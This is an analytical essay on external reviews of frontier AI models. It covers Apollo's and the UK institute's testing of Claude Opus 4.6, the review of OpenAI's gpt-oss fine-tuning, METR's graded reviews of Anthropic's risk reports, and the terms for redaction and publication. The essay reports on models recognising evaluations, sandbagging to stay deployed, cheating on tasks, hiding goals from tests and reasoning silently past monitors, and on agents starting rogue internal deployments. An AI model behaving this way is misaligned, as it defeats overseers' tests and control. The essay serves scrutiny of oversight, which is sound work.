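*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on LessWrong, complains that Anthropic buried the episode as "a procedural footnote" when it should have been an alarm. "Footnote" is a little unfair, because the paragraph has its own numbered section, at the same level as the sections on testers that did report results. But Anthropic did treat the episode mostly as procedural. It opened the paragraph by saying that the engagement "did not yield conclusive results", and in the card's introduction it thanked the external testers "for their assessment" without mentioning that one of them had declined to give any.

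The paragraph says that Apollo had no opinion on the model's alignment, which is a procedural point. It also says that Apollo, which specialises in testing for scheming, did not expect its existing tests to reveal much about this model. That second point is a finding, and it matters for the rest of the card because a model that recognises Apollo's tests may recognise Anthropic's too.

Anthropic responds to this about 25 pages earlier. It wrote that it did not think the model's awareness of evaluations was preventing the company from learning about important alignment issues, because it had improved its tests, could study the model's internal workings, and had records of how the model behaved in real use during pilots. Apollo presumably had little of this, so it's possible that only Anthropic's tests were informative. It would still have helped to put the two views side by side. They amount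 to a disagreement about whether behavioural tests can support a conclusion about this model, and a reader has to connect two distant passages to notice it.

The UK AI Security Institute faced the same problem but responded differently. In three working days of testing, it found no instances of the model sabotaging safety research, but it warned that the model might behave differently in real life than in its scenarios. It also measured how often the model mentioned being in an evaluation, which was in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with around 11% for two earlier Claude models. Yet when the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was the evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model. The institute thus found that the model could recognise tests well but seldom mentioned being in one, whereas Apollo found that it mentioned this a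 lot. Differences between their scenarios may explain the discrepancy, but the two adjacent sections of the card do not discuss it.

Apollo has reported results even when a model suspected it was being tested. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, includes 26 evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Apollo found that GPT-5 deceived in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about the purpose of the evaluations. Reporting this may be consistent with Apollo's silence on Claude Opus 4.6. A tester learns something worrying when a model deceives despite suspecting a test, but very little when the model behaves well. An evaluator is therefore more likely to withhold a verdict when it has seen nothing bad, so Apollo's silence probably does not conceal an alarming finding, though it had done only preliminary tests.

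### Outside recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025 as open-weight models, so anyone can download and retrain them, and OpenAI cannot take them back. OpenAI therefore tried to build a dangerous version itself by training gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests and to become as good as possible at biology and hacking. It calls this process malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below its High capability threshold in both areas.

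Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft of the paper, some unpublished details and results from applying the method to a different model, o4-mini. They also had a one-hour session to ask questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled urgent. An appendix describes the adopted recommendations and explains why OpenAI rejected the other three urgent ones.

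METR (2025) published its own account on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned better testing, and would take no more than 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Even if OpenAI had adopted all 17 of METR's recommendations, METR would not have endorsed the release.

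Readers can check the two accounts against a third source, the technical paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The accounts match the paper better on some recommendations than on others.

METR's most important request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, with reasons. It also wanted OpenAI to justify using ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA mattered because OpenAI had classified an earlier model, o3, as below High in biology, and it was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI lists the request among those it implemented, saying that it clarified the criteria and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment.

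METR rated the same request as only partly addressed. OpenAI had explained what ProtocolQA adds, but had not published clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would need to exceed. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

METR's version fits the paper better. Wallace and colleagues define High in words (for biology, giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats) and describe the final decision as a holistic process, so readers can't interpret some of the scores. On one test of tacit laboratory knowledge, for example, all the models OpenAI tested beat a baseline of 63% (the score of an expert at the 80th percentile), but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Readers can't tell whether this is a pass or a fail because they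 don't know which baseline counts.

OpenAI's account of another recommendation is more accurate than METR's. METR asked for plots showing how much better the model does in biology and hacking when it gets more attempts or more computing time per question. OpenAI wrote that it added plots for both areas. METR counted the request as implemented but credited OpenAI with plots for only one evaluation, in biology. It seems to have overlooked the paper's hacking plots, one of which Wallace and colleagues use to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

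Sometimes both sides agree that OpenAI implemented a recommendation but describe different work. METR asked for more checks on the robustness of ProtocolQA. According to METR, an earlier version of the test overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI writes that the model never refused, and that it added training data on debugging protocols and built a similar new test whose questions are not online. Both accounts may be true, but only METR tells readers that the original test was faulty.

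One urgent recommendation that OpenAI rejected was to apply "best-of-N scaffolding" to all the evaluations, which means having the model produce several answers and picking the best. OpenAI replied that it had done some of these experiments elsewhere and expected limited gains from more. The paper partly supports this. In hacking, neither best-of-N nor the other extra methods OpenAI tried improved results by more than four percentage points. For biology, Wallace and colleagues report only that taking the most common of several answers did not help on one test, and they acknowledge in their list of limitations that best-of-N and similar methods could improve performance. OpenAI's reply is therefore reasonable for hacking but less convincing for biology, where the model came closest to the threshold.

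Another rejected recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from OpenAI's criteria because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provides a unique safety signal and that larger changes to the criteria were out of scope. Dropping ProtocolQA would have weakened the case for putting models below High, because it was the only one of the original four tests on which o3 fell short of experts. Some of the case would have remained, since every model also fell short of experts on the new troubleshooting test. OpenAI does not mention this consequence in its account of the recommendation or in its reply. The third rejected recommendation concerned how to compare open and closed models when the closed ones refuse to answer. OpenAI replied that closed models almost never refused in these tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

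None of these three is among the six recommendations that METR classed as urgent. They probably came from SecureBio or Kang, but OpenAI does not identify who recommended what, which also makes the totals hard to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made 5, so at most 11 could be urgent (METR's six plus these 5), yet OpenAI reports 12. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, but readers can't check because it does not list the eight less urgent ones that it rejected. METR also writes that OpenAI counted 9 of METR's recommendations as incorporated, whereas METR counts 8. The difference is presumably the request for clear criteria.

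METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI made it remove one reference to differences between the early draft of the paper and the published version. OpenAI considers drafts confidential. The reference was about the request for clear criteria, the one item whose status the two sides dispute. So readers can't tell whether OpenAI became clearer or vaguer about its criteria after METR's review.

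### What readers can check with each form

| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Quoted findings and advice, then a reply | Note of no assessment | Itemised list with reasons |
| Whose words | Apollo's, then Anthropic's | Apollo's and Anthropic's jointly | OpenAI's |
| What the evaluator saw | An early snapshot, on an unstated date | Two checkpoints, with dates | A draft, unpublished details and results from o4-mini |
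| Can readers match criticisms to changes? | Only roughly | Not applicable | Yes, for the listed items |
| Main gap | No retest before release | No discussion of what it means for other tests | Eight rejected items and the names of who recommended what |

Of the three, Anthropic's narrative about Claude Opus 4 best conveys how serious the criticism was. It quotes Apollo's own words, which are clearly more than a minor reservation. A list with an entry like "reduce deception: implemented" would have conveyed this much less well. But the narrative makes it hard to trace what happened to each finding. For example, Apollo reported that the snapshot would underperform on purpose to avoid losing its chance of deployment, and Anthropic's reply does not address this separately.

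The list makes disagreements easier to trace. OpenAI and METR both went through the recommendations one by one, so an outsider can find the exact point on which they differ and look it up in the paper. But a list of recommendations about method leaves out results. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's researchers write in the paper that the model performed similarly to o3 on average across SecureBio's automated tests, while OpenAI reports in the model card that SecureBio found it to be below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both may be accurate, since SecureBio did more than the automated tests, but someone who read only the card would get a more reassuring impression.

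Later documents have kept some of these forms and dropped others. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, published that August, lists no outside test in its alignment section, perhaps because the model was only a moderate upgrade. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 again printed evaluators' own words, and Anthropic's newer cards still do so in passages drafted by METR. The UK institute's passage on Claude Opus 4.6 also avoided the main problem with Apollo's 2025 advice, because the institute later confirmed that its conclusions seemed representative of the final model. The closest recent equivalent to Apollo's note that it had not made an assessment is METR's statement, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, that it had not assessed that model's alignment.

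The GPT-5.6 card has no equivalent of OpenAI's list for the findings of the four unnamed organisations that attacked the safeguards. This omission is easier to justify than it would have been for gpt-oss, because a detailed list of jailbreaks could help attackers, but OpenAI could have reported the number and severity of the findings without helping them. METR now does something similar itself by grading the issues it raises in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

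## METR's graded reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026

OpenAI's list for gpt-oss let readers follow individual recommendations but did not show whether the reviewers believed OpenAI's conclusions. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, published in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, did show whether METR believed Anthropic's conclusions. METR graded each claim and separately graded the support for it.

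METR agreed in all three reviews that the risk in question was very low, but in the last it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this.

### How METR grades a report

METR begins by picking out the claims on which the developer's argument depends. Anthropic does not mark these itself, so METR decides which ones count, and it sometimes paraphrases or merges them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the May review, asks three questions about each claim:

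- Adequacy of information: did Anthropic explain the evidence clearly, or could it easily clear up an ambiguity by sharing more?
- Analytical rigor: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic's confidence in it about right?
- Agreement: is there strong evidence for the claim, either in Anthropic's report or elsewhere?

Only the question about agreement explicitly allows for evidence from elsewhere. METR can therefore agree with a claim and still grade it poorly for rigor, so the format can record disagreement about the support for a claim separately from disagreement about the claim itself.

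METR also lists its individual objections and labels each one by severity. The most severe objection determines the claim's grade for information or rigor:

| Objection | What it means | Resulting grade |
|---|---|---|
| Minor issue | Very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion | Sufficient |
| Significant issue | Creates real doubt about the claim or part of it, but does not affect the key conclusion | Significant issue(s); "Non-critical" in October 2025 |
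| Critical issue | Severe enough that METR significantly disagrees with the key conclusion | Critical issue(s) |

A claim can have several minor issues and still be graded "Sufficient". METR rated its agreement as "Agree", "Mostly agree" or "Uncertain", but did not define these ratings. None of the three reviews contains a critical issue or a "Disagree" rating.

METR calls a flaw "critical" only if it changes METR's view of the key conclusion, which METR may accept for its own reasons. Oddly, a developer could therefore present very poor evidence and get no rating worse than "significant", as long as METR had found better evidence elsewhere. Something close to this happened in the May review.

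### October 2025: silent reasoning in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's pilot report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would commit sabotage that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR graded 16 claims and agreed with 14. It mostly agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that the model is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

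Anthropic had argued that a model plotting something complicated would need to write out its reasoning, where monitors could catch it. METR's main disagreement was that some misaligned reasoning might be "instinctual", or simple enough that the model wouldn't need to write it down. For example, a model might learn to recognise a test without any visible reasoning, and then behave well only because it was being tested. METR considered significant sabotage of this kind unlikely, given experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities, so the disagreement only slightly reduced METR's confidence.

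The review also uncovered a mistake. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. A model trained under such pressure could learn to leave those intentions out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic made the correction before publication, so METR's grades cannot reflect METR's contribution, and readers know about it only from the appendix on the review process.

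METR had limited means of checking Anthropic's other answers. It planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4. Anthropic redacted this estimate from its public report, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR supported both redactions but told readers that its assessment depended partly on the redacted information.

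*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the announcement of the risk report, summarised the outcome fairly. It stated that METR and an internal review team had both endorsed the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and that the team that wrote the risk report did not endorse every concern. The announcement does not identify the concerns that team rejected, so it is unclear whether Anthropic accepted METR's point about silent reasoning. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had at least explained why it rejected the urgent recommendations.

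### March 2026: whether Claude Opus 4.6 could hide its goals

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached the same overall verdict about Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR agreed outright with only 9 of the 15 claims it graded. The two reviews are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic had already revised the pilot report in response to METR's criticism. Still, METR found the argument for the newer model weaker, which the verdicts alone do not show.

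METR was "Uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment tests. Apollo had given no verdict on the model a month earlier because of the same problem. METR's review showed the doubt in a table next to the claim, which the system card did not do.

Anthropic had argued that it generated new test scenarios for every run, so the model could not learn to recognise them. METR expected the model to notice that such scenarios were artificial anyway. METR was also worried about misbehaviour that the alignment tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, for example, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different infrastructure and checks for cheating. Cheating on a software task is very different from having a hidden plan, but the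 cheating suggested that the tests could miss other problems.

These doubts also affected METR's ratings of specific routes to catastrophe. METR only mostly agreed that the model posed little risk of subtly underperforming on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or sabotaging decisions within governments. Anthropic relied on its alignment tests for all three claims.

METR could agree overall because Anthropic had other arguments, including the model's limited ability to carry out complex plans without anyone noticing. METR also gave some weight to the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against a reckless model but weaker evidence against one that hides its goals and waits for a better opportunity, which was the possibility METR was uncertain about.

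Some of METR's objections are labeled "resolved by private correspondence", meaning that Anthropic gave METR information that satisfied it but was not in the report. For instance, METR wanted to know whether the model reasons openly about its decisions to cheat. Anthropic replied that the model generally does so on the relevant test, and METR dropped the objection. In another case, METR reported that Anthropic had explained why the model now refused fewer safety research tasks, but did not pass on the explanation, so readers cannot judge whether it would have satisfied them too.

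In private answers to METR, Anthropic said that the report's experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to commit sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had noticed.

### May 2026: a survey of 16 employees

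Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a five-page section on automated research and development. The concern is that AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems doing most of the research could pursue dangerous goals of their own. Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe at "very low" because it considered Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to automate all the work involved.

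The model scored too high on several of the tests that could have shown this. It reached or nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that Anthropic had chosen as the level of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on surveying 16 technical staff about whether better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent) could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met this threshold.

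Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, and METR found that the result showed much less than it seemed to. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Anthropic could have reported the same result even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, which is not very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

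Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, but after reading summaries of the exchanges, it had no reason to think the pressure had been strong in this case.

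Even gentle follow-ups can bias a survey if they go only to people on one side. Some of the eleven who gave the lowest answer may also have misread the question, but Anthropic followed up only with the five whose answers implied more risk, so corrections could only make the model look less capable.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. METR wanted Anthropic to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and that one did not directly answer. A single response changes little about the risk, but METR called this a significant issue because it made Anthropic's description of its main evidence inaccurate.

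METR had made the same mistake in its March review, where it wrote that all five respondents had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise from the private correspondence for the May review. Even for a survey this small, a reviewer needed to know how each person had responded to find the error, because the published summary did not reveal it.

METR also raised three issues that it called minor. The sample was small. The survey's opening line told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a particular safety level in Anthropic's policy. The crucial question appeared in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a low answer. METR was more concerned about whether employees can answer such questions accurately at all. Having run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, it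 doubted that people are good judges of that effect, especially for a model they have barely used.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument, which took the model's inability to fully automate research as sufficient reason to consider the risk low. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans only chose the direction. Research would not be fully automated then, but it could go far faster and bring many of the same dangers. This was probably METR's most important objection, and the speed of AI research became the main subject of its later work with Anthropic.

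METR also wanted Anthropic to defend its use of AI research as an early indicator for other fields. If models automate AI research before weapons research, for example, then a model that cannot automate AI research is unlikely to automate weapons research. METR thought this assumption was probably right, but Anthropic had given no argument for it.

### What "METR agreed" leaves out

METR's ratings of the five claims, from its updated review, were:

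| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
| That is enough to treat the risk as low for now | Significant issue(s) | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issue(s) | Sufficient | Agree |
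| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |
| Anthropic must write fuller reports if it becomes less confident about the model's limits | Sufficient | Not rated | Agree |

METR accepted Anthropic's premise about the model and its conclusion about the risk, but was uncertain whether the premise was enough to support the conclusion. Summarizing the review as "METR agreed" would omit that uncertainty. Counting the ratings would not help much, because one of the four "Agree" ratings covers little more than a promise to write longer reports if things change.

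The table also omits the reason for METR's agreement. METR (2026) wrote that if it had relied only on the evidence in the original Risk Report, it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. Anthropic's private evidence helped but was not enough by itself. Without the outside evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

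Much of this outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its report. METR's agreement in May therefore meant that Anthropic had turned out to be right about Claude Opus 4.6, but not that it had made an adequate case in February. This distinction matters most for future models, because a developer deciding whether to release one cannot point to months of uneventful public use and has to rely on the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

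A fair one-sentence summary would be that METR agreed the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

### Original and updated reviews

Anthropic published its pilot report and METR's review on the same day, so it could fix problems before readers saw them. In 2026 it published its reports before METR's reviews, so METR's objections concerned text that was already public. METR responded by publishing two versions of each review. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the update covers the report with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

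Anthropic sent METR a revised version of the sabotage report on 3 March. In its updated review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It also changed its rating of one main claim, that Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, from "Mostly agree" to "Agree". METR remained unsure whether the model could hide such goals.

The May update drops only two issues. One is the miscounted survey response. The other is that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left out "modest" in the Risk Report. This made the result sound slightly stronger, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough might still expect larger ones to work.

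Both times, METR advised readers to use the original review, explaining that it assesses the report as METR first received it. The May reviews show why this matters. In the executive summary of the update, METR wrote that it "did not have any issues" with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR added in a footnote that this assumes Anthropic will correct the survey result, which Anthropic had not yet done when METR published the review. People who skimmed the update could have thought that METR had checked Anthropic's statement about the 16 employees and found it accurate, when METR had found it wrong. The appendix describes both issues that METR removed, but few readers get that far.

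It is unclear whether Anthropic made the corrections. On 8 May, METR said it expected a revision of the Risk Report, as METR (2026) had done for the sabotage report in March. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy, last updated on 26 May, has no entry about a revision of either report, but the log may not cover every edit. METR promised a further review if a revised report contained changes that materially affected its opinions, but it did not promise to tell readers if no revision appeared. It would have been safer to publish the update only after Anthropic had published the correction.

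### Timing, redactions and the veto

| Review | METR's access began | Draft review sent to Anthropic | Published | Changes during Anthropic's publication review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August 2025 | Several rounds, undated | 28 October 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February 2026 | 25 February | 12 March 2026 | METR rephrased one minor issue |
| Automated research section | 6 March 2026 | 14 April, after a list of disagreements on 25 March | 8 May 2026 | None |

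The May review took nine weeks, and by then Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model. METR noted that neither the section nor its review applied to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. A slow review can still improve the next risk report, but it does little for people who want a second opinion on the newest model.

In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could disclose whether it had. Anthropic redacted nothing in May, and METR could even quote the wording of survey questions that Anthropic had shared privately. In March, METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in scale and training. It disclosed the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

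Anthropic could also veto publication of either review, which METR attributed to the review process still being a pilot. For the October 2025 review, METR described only a check for confidential information and an informal understanding that Anthropic would not use the check to approve conclusions about risk.

A developer's veto over publication makes it hard to learn anything from how often published reviews agree with the developer. If Anthropic would have blocked any review that rejected its main conclusion, every published review would have agreed with Anthropic, however often METR disagreed in private. Each agreement would still be informative if people knew that METR was reviewing that report, because they could have noticed if no review appeared. Anthropic allowed METR to state publicly, throughout both 2026 reviews, that they were under way. This made the veto much less harmful, although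 it only helps if METR uses the permission and somebody notices when a review fails to appear.

An evaluator may also soften its findings to avoid a veto. The May review is some evidence against this, since METR said in the executive summary that it would likely have disagreed, and Anthropic did not veto the review. But METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews, so they don't show whether Anthropic would have vetoed a review that rejected its main conclusion. METR wanted future agreements to drop the general veto and let Anthropic check only for information it needed to redact.

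Even without a veto, a developer could choose reviewers who are likely to agree with it. Anthropic took a step to address this on 29 April, two days after METR sent Anthropic the final versions of the May review. According to Anthropic's log, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can now request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz (2026) urged it, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, to request one for at least the next report.

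## Redactions and publication rights in METR's assessments of 2026

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's reviews of March and May 2026, but it removed almost nothing from them. In November, by contrast, METR published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR worked under several sets of terms that year, so readers can easily mistake which terms applied to a given document.

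### Who controlled what in the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was about rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of private information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in February and March, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the coming months.

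METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as notice and told them it was not asking for approval. In response to their comments, it made small edits for accuracy and added some information.

METR therefore had editorial control of the public report, but the companies controlled part of the evidence. If the best example of an agent getting past a monitor came from a company's private logs, the company could make METR leave it out, but could not stop METR from concluding that agents might get past monitors. Readers would then see less evidence for that conclusion than METR had.

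METR stated at the start of the report that, apart from the redactions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The companies had removed more than this statement suggests. METR explained in a footnote that it had noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. The companies had also removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims. Removing such a detail may not change a conclusion, but it gives skeptics less reason to accept it.

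The companies could also have details anonymised, and METR tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between them. Readers learn what agents at the four companies could plausibly do, but can't easily tell whether one company was in a much worse position than the others. A regulator would probably find that comparison more useful than the pooled verdict. Still, a pooled report is better than none, and some of the companies might have refused to take part in a ranking.

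A company could exit silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. Since METR wrote the private reports first, a company could apparently read METR's findings and then withdraw without anyone outside knowing. This is milder than a veto over the whole report, because the other companies' results would still appear, but it has the same effect for the company that leaves. Silent exits could also make the industry look safer than it is, since the companies with the worst private reports have the most reason to leave. The evaluator also loses some leverage, because a company that withdraws publicly has to explain why.

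METR held back some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. These probably didn't belong in any report, but METR listed the omissions among the effects of its need for good relationships with companies, alongside the silent exit and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. This suggests that it might have kept some of the claims if it hadn't needed to work with the companies again. METR wrote only that it left out such claims "in some cases", so readers don't know how often it did so or which companies benefited.

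One reader commented under METR's online summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right as long as evaluation is voluntary. METR stood by its conclusions, but wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

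Findings can also reach the public in stages. METR published its three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring on 26 March but did not discuss some of the findings until the Frontier Risk Report. Readers of the March post had no way of knowing when the rest would appear.

### The terms announced in October

METR set out new terms on 14 October 2026 in *Our approach to working with AI companies*, and Anthropic published its own announcement a day later. METR's terms give the developer no veto. The developer can redact only information in specified categories, and METR may comment on the redactions.

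When a developer may redact only set categories of information, the evaluator has grounds to object to other redactions. If the list covers only training methods, for example, METR can object when the developer tries to remove an embarrassing survey result. If the developer may remove anything that is not already public, METR can only ask it to reconsider.

Anthropic said it could not share all the information relevant to its safety work because some of it would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that six METR staff received company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's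 own risk team. According to its headline, Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These terms did not cover the first review to appear, on 20 October, which was about the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed before the announcement to do this review. Anthropic could veto or redact any part of it, and the reviewers did not have the level of access that Anthropic had just described in public. They expected different terms to govern later work.

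Anthropic used neither power, so the old terms probably did little harm to this review. But anyone who read Anthropic's announcement from five days earlier and skipped the note at the top of the review would have thought the authors had more access and independence than they did.

The two posts METR published on 5 November are harder to classify. One reviews the section on automated research and development (R&D) in the same risk report, and the other is METR's own assessment of how much AI is accelerating R&D at Anthropic. In both, METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a much broader right than redacting set categories. But METR also linked to its October approach when it explained that it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

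The most likely explanation is that an older redaction right applied alongside the newer right to disclose. METR started the assessment on 12 August, two months before the announcement, and finished two weeks after it. Alternatively, the set categories may have been so broad that METR summarised them as any non-public information. In that case, the October terms would be less of an improvement than they appear.

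| Publication or terms | Could a company block it? | What could a company remove? | What could METR tell readers about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | No, but it could withdraw silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted those it judged highly relevant |
| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Yes | Any part | METR reported that there were none |
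| Review of the automated R&D section, 5 November | METR mentions only redaction | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them |
| Assessment of R&D acceleration, 5 November | METR mentions only redaction | Any non-public information | The same |
| Terms announced in October | No | Set categories of information | METR is free to comment |

A right to remove any non-public information covers nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company. It could arguably cover conclusions too, since a growth rate that METR calculates from private scores is not public until someone publishes it. In practice, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its ability to share more seems to have depended a good deal on Anthropic's restraint.

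### The public and private versions of the August risk report

Anthropic published its second full risk report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

Anthropic had also changed the focus of its argument. In May, METR (2026) had criticised it for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate R&D long before automating it fully. The August report addressed acceleration directly, and its public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The press repeated this with little change. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described "early signs" of acceleration and said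 that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what METR, which had the private version, disclosed about it. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

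METR seems right about this. The public statement fairly reported Anthropic's best guess, and Anthropic had a reason for leaning towards a lower number. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could also describe a speed-up of 1.2, which is very different from 1.97. It also sounds like a finding that Anthropic had stayed below the threshold, when Anthropic privately thought it might have crossed it.

The difference probably arose because whoever wrote the public version simplified a messy estimate, and the simplification happened to be reassuring. Confidentiality is not a convincing explanation. In November, Anthropic let METR publish both the 1.97 figure and the sentence about exceeding 2. Either could have become less sensitive in three months, but it is hard to see how a competitor could have used them in August.

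Readers learned about the difference only because METR was allowed to compare the two versions. OpenAI had not allowed this for gpt-oss, and made METR remove a reference to how an early draft differed from the published paper. The right to describe differences between private and public versions may be more important than it sounds, because it discourages developers from expressing more confidence in public than in private.

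The disputed line bears on METR's split verdict that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. METR could agree about the risk without agreeing about the threshold because a speed-up of 1.97 is not meaningfully safer than one of 2.03. Anthropic privately thought it might have exceeded a factor of 2, and METR claimed only that a crossing was plausible, so the private version was closer to METR's view than the public version was.

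### METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing

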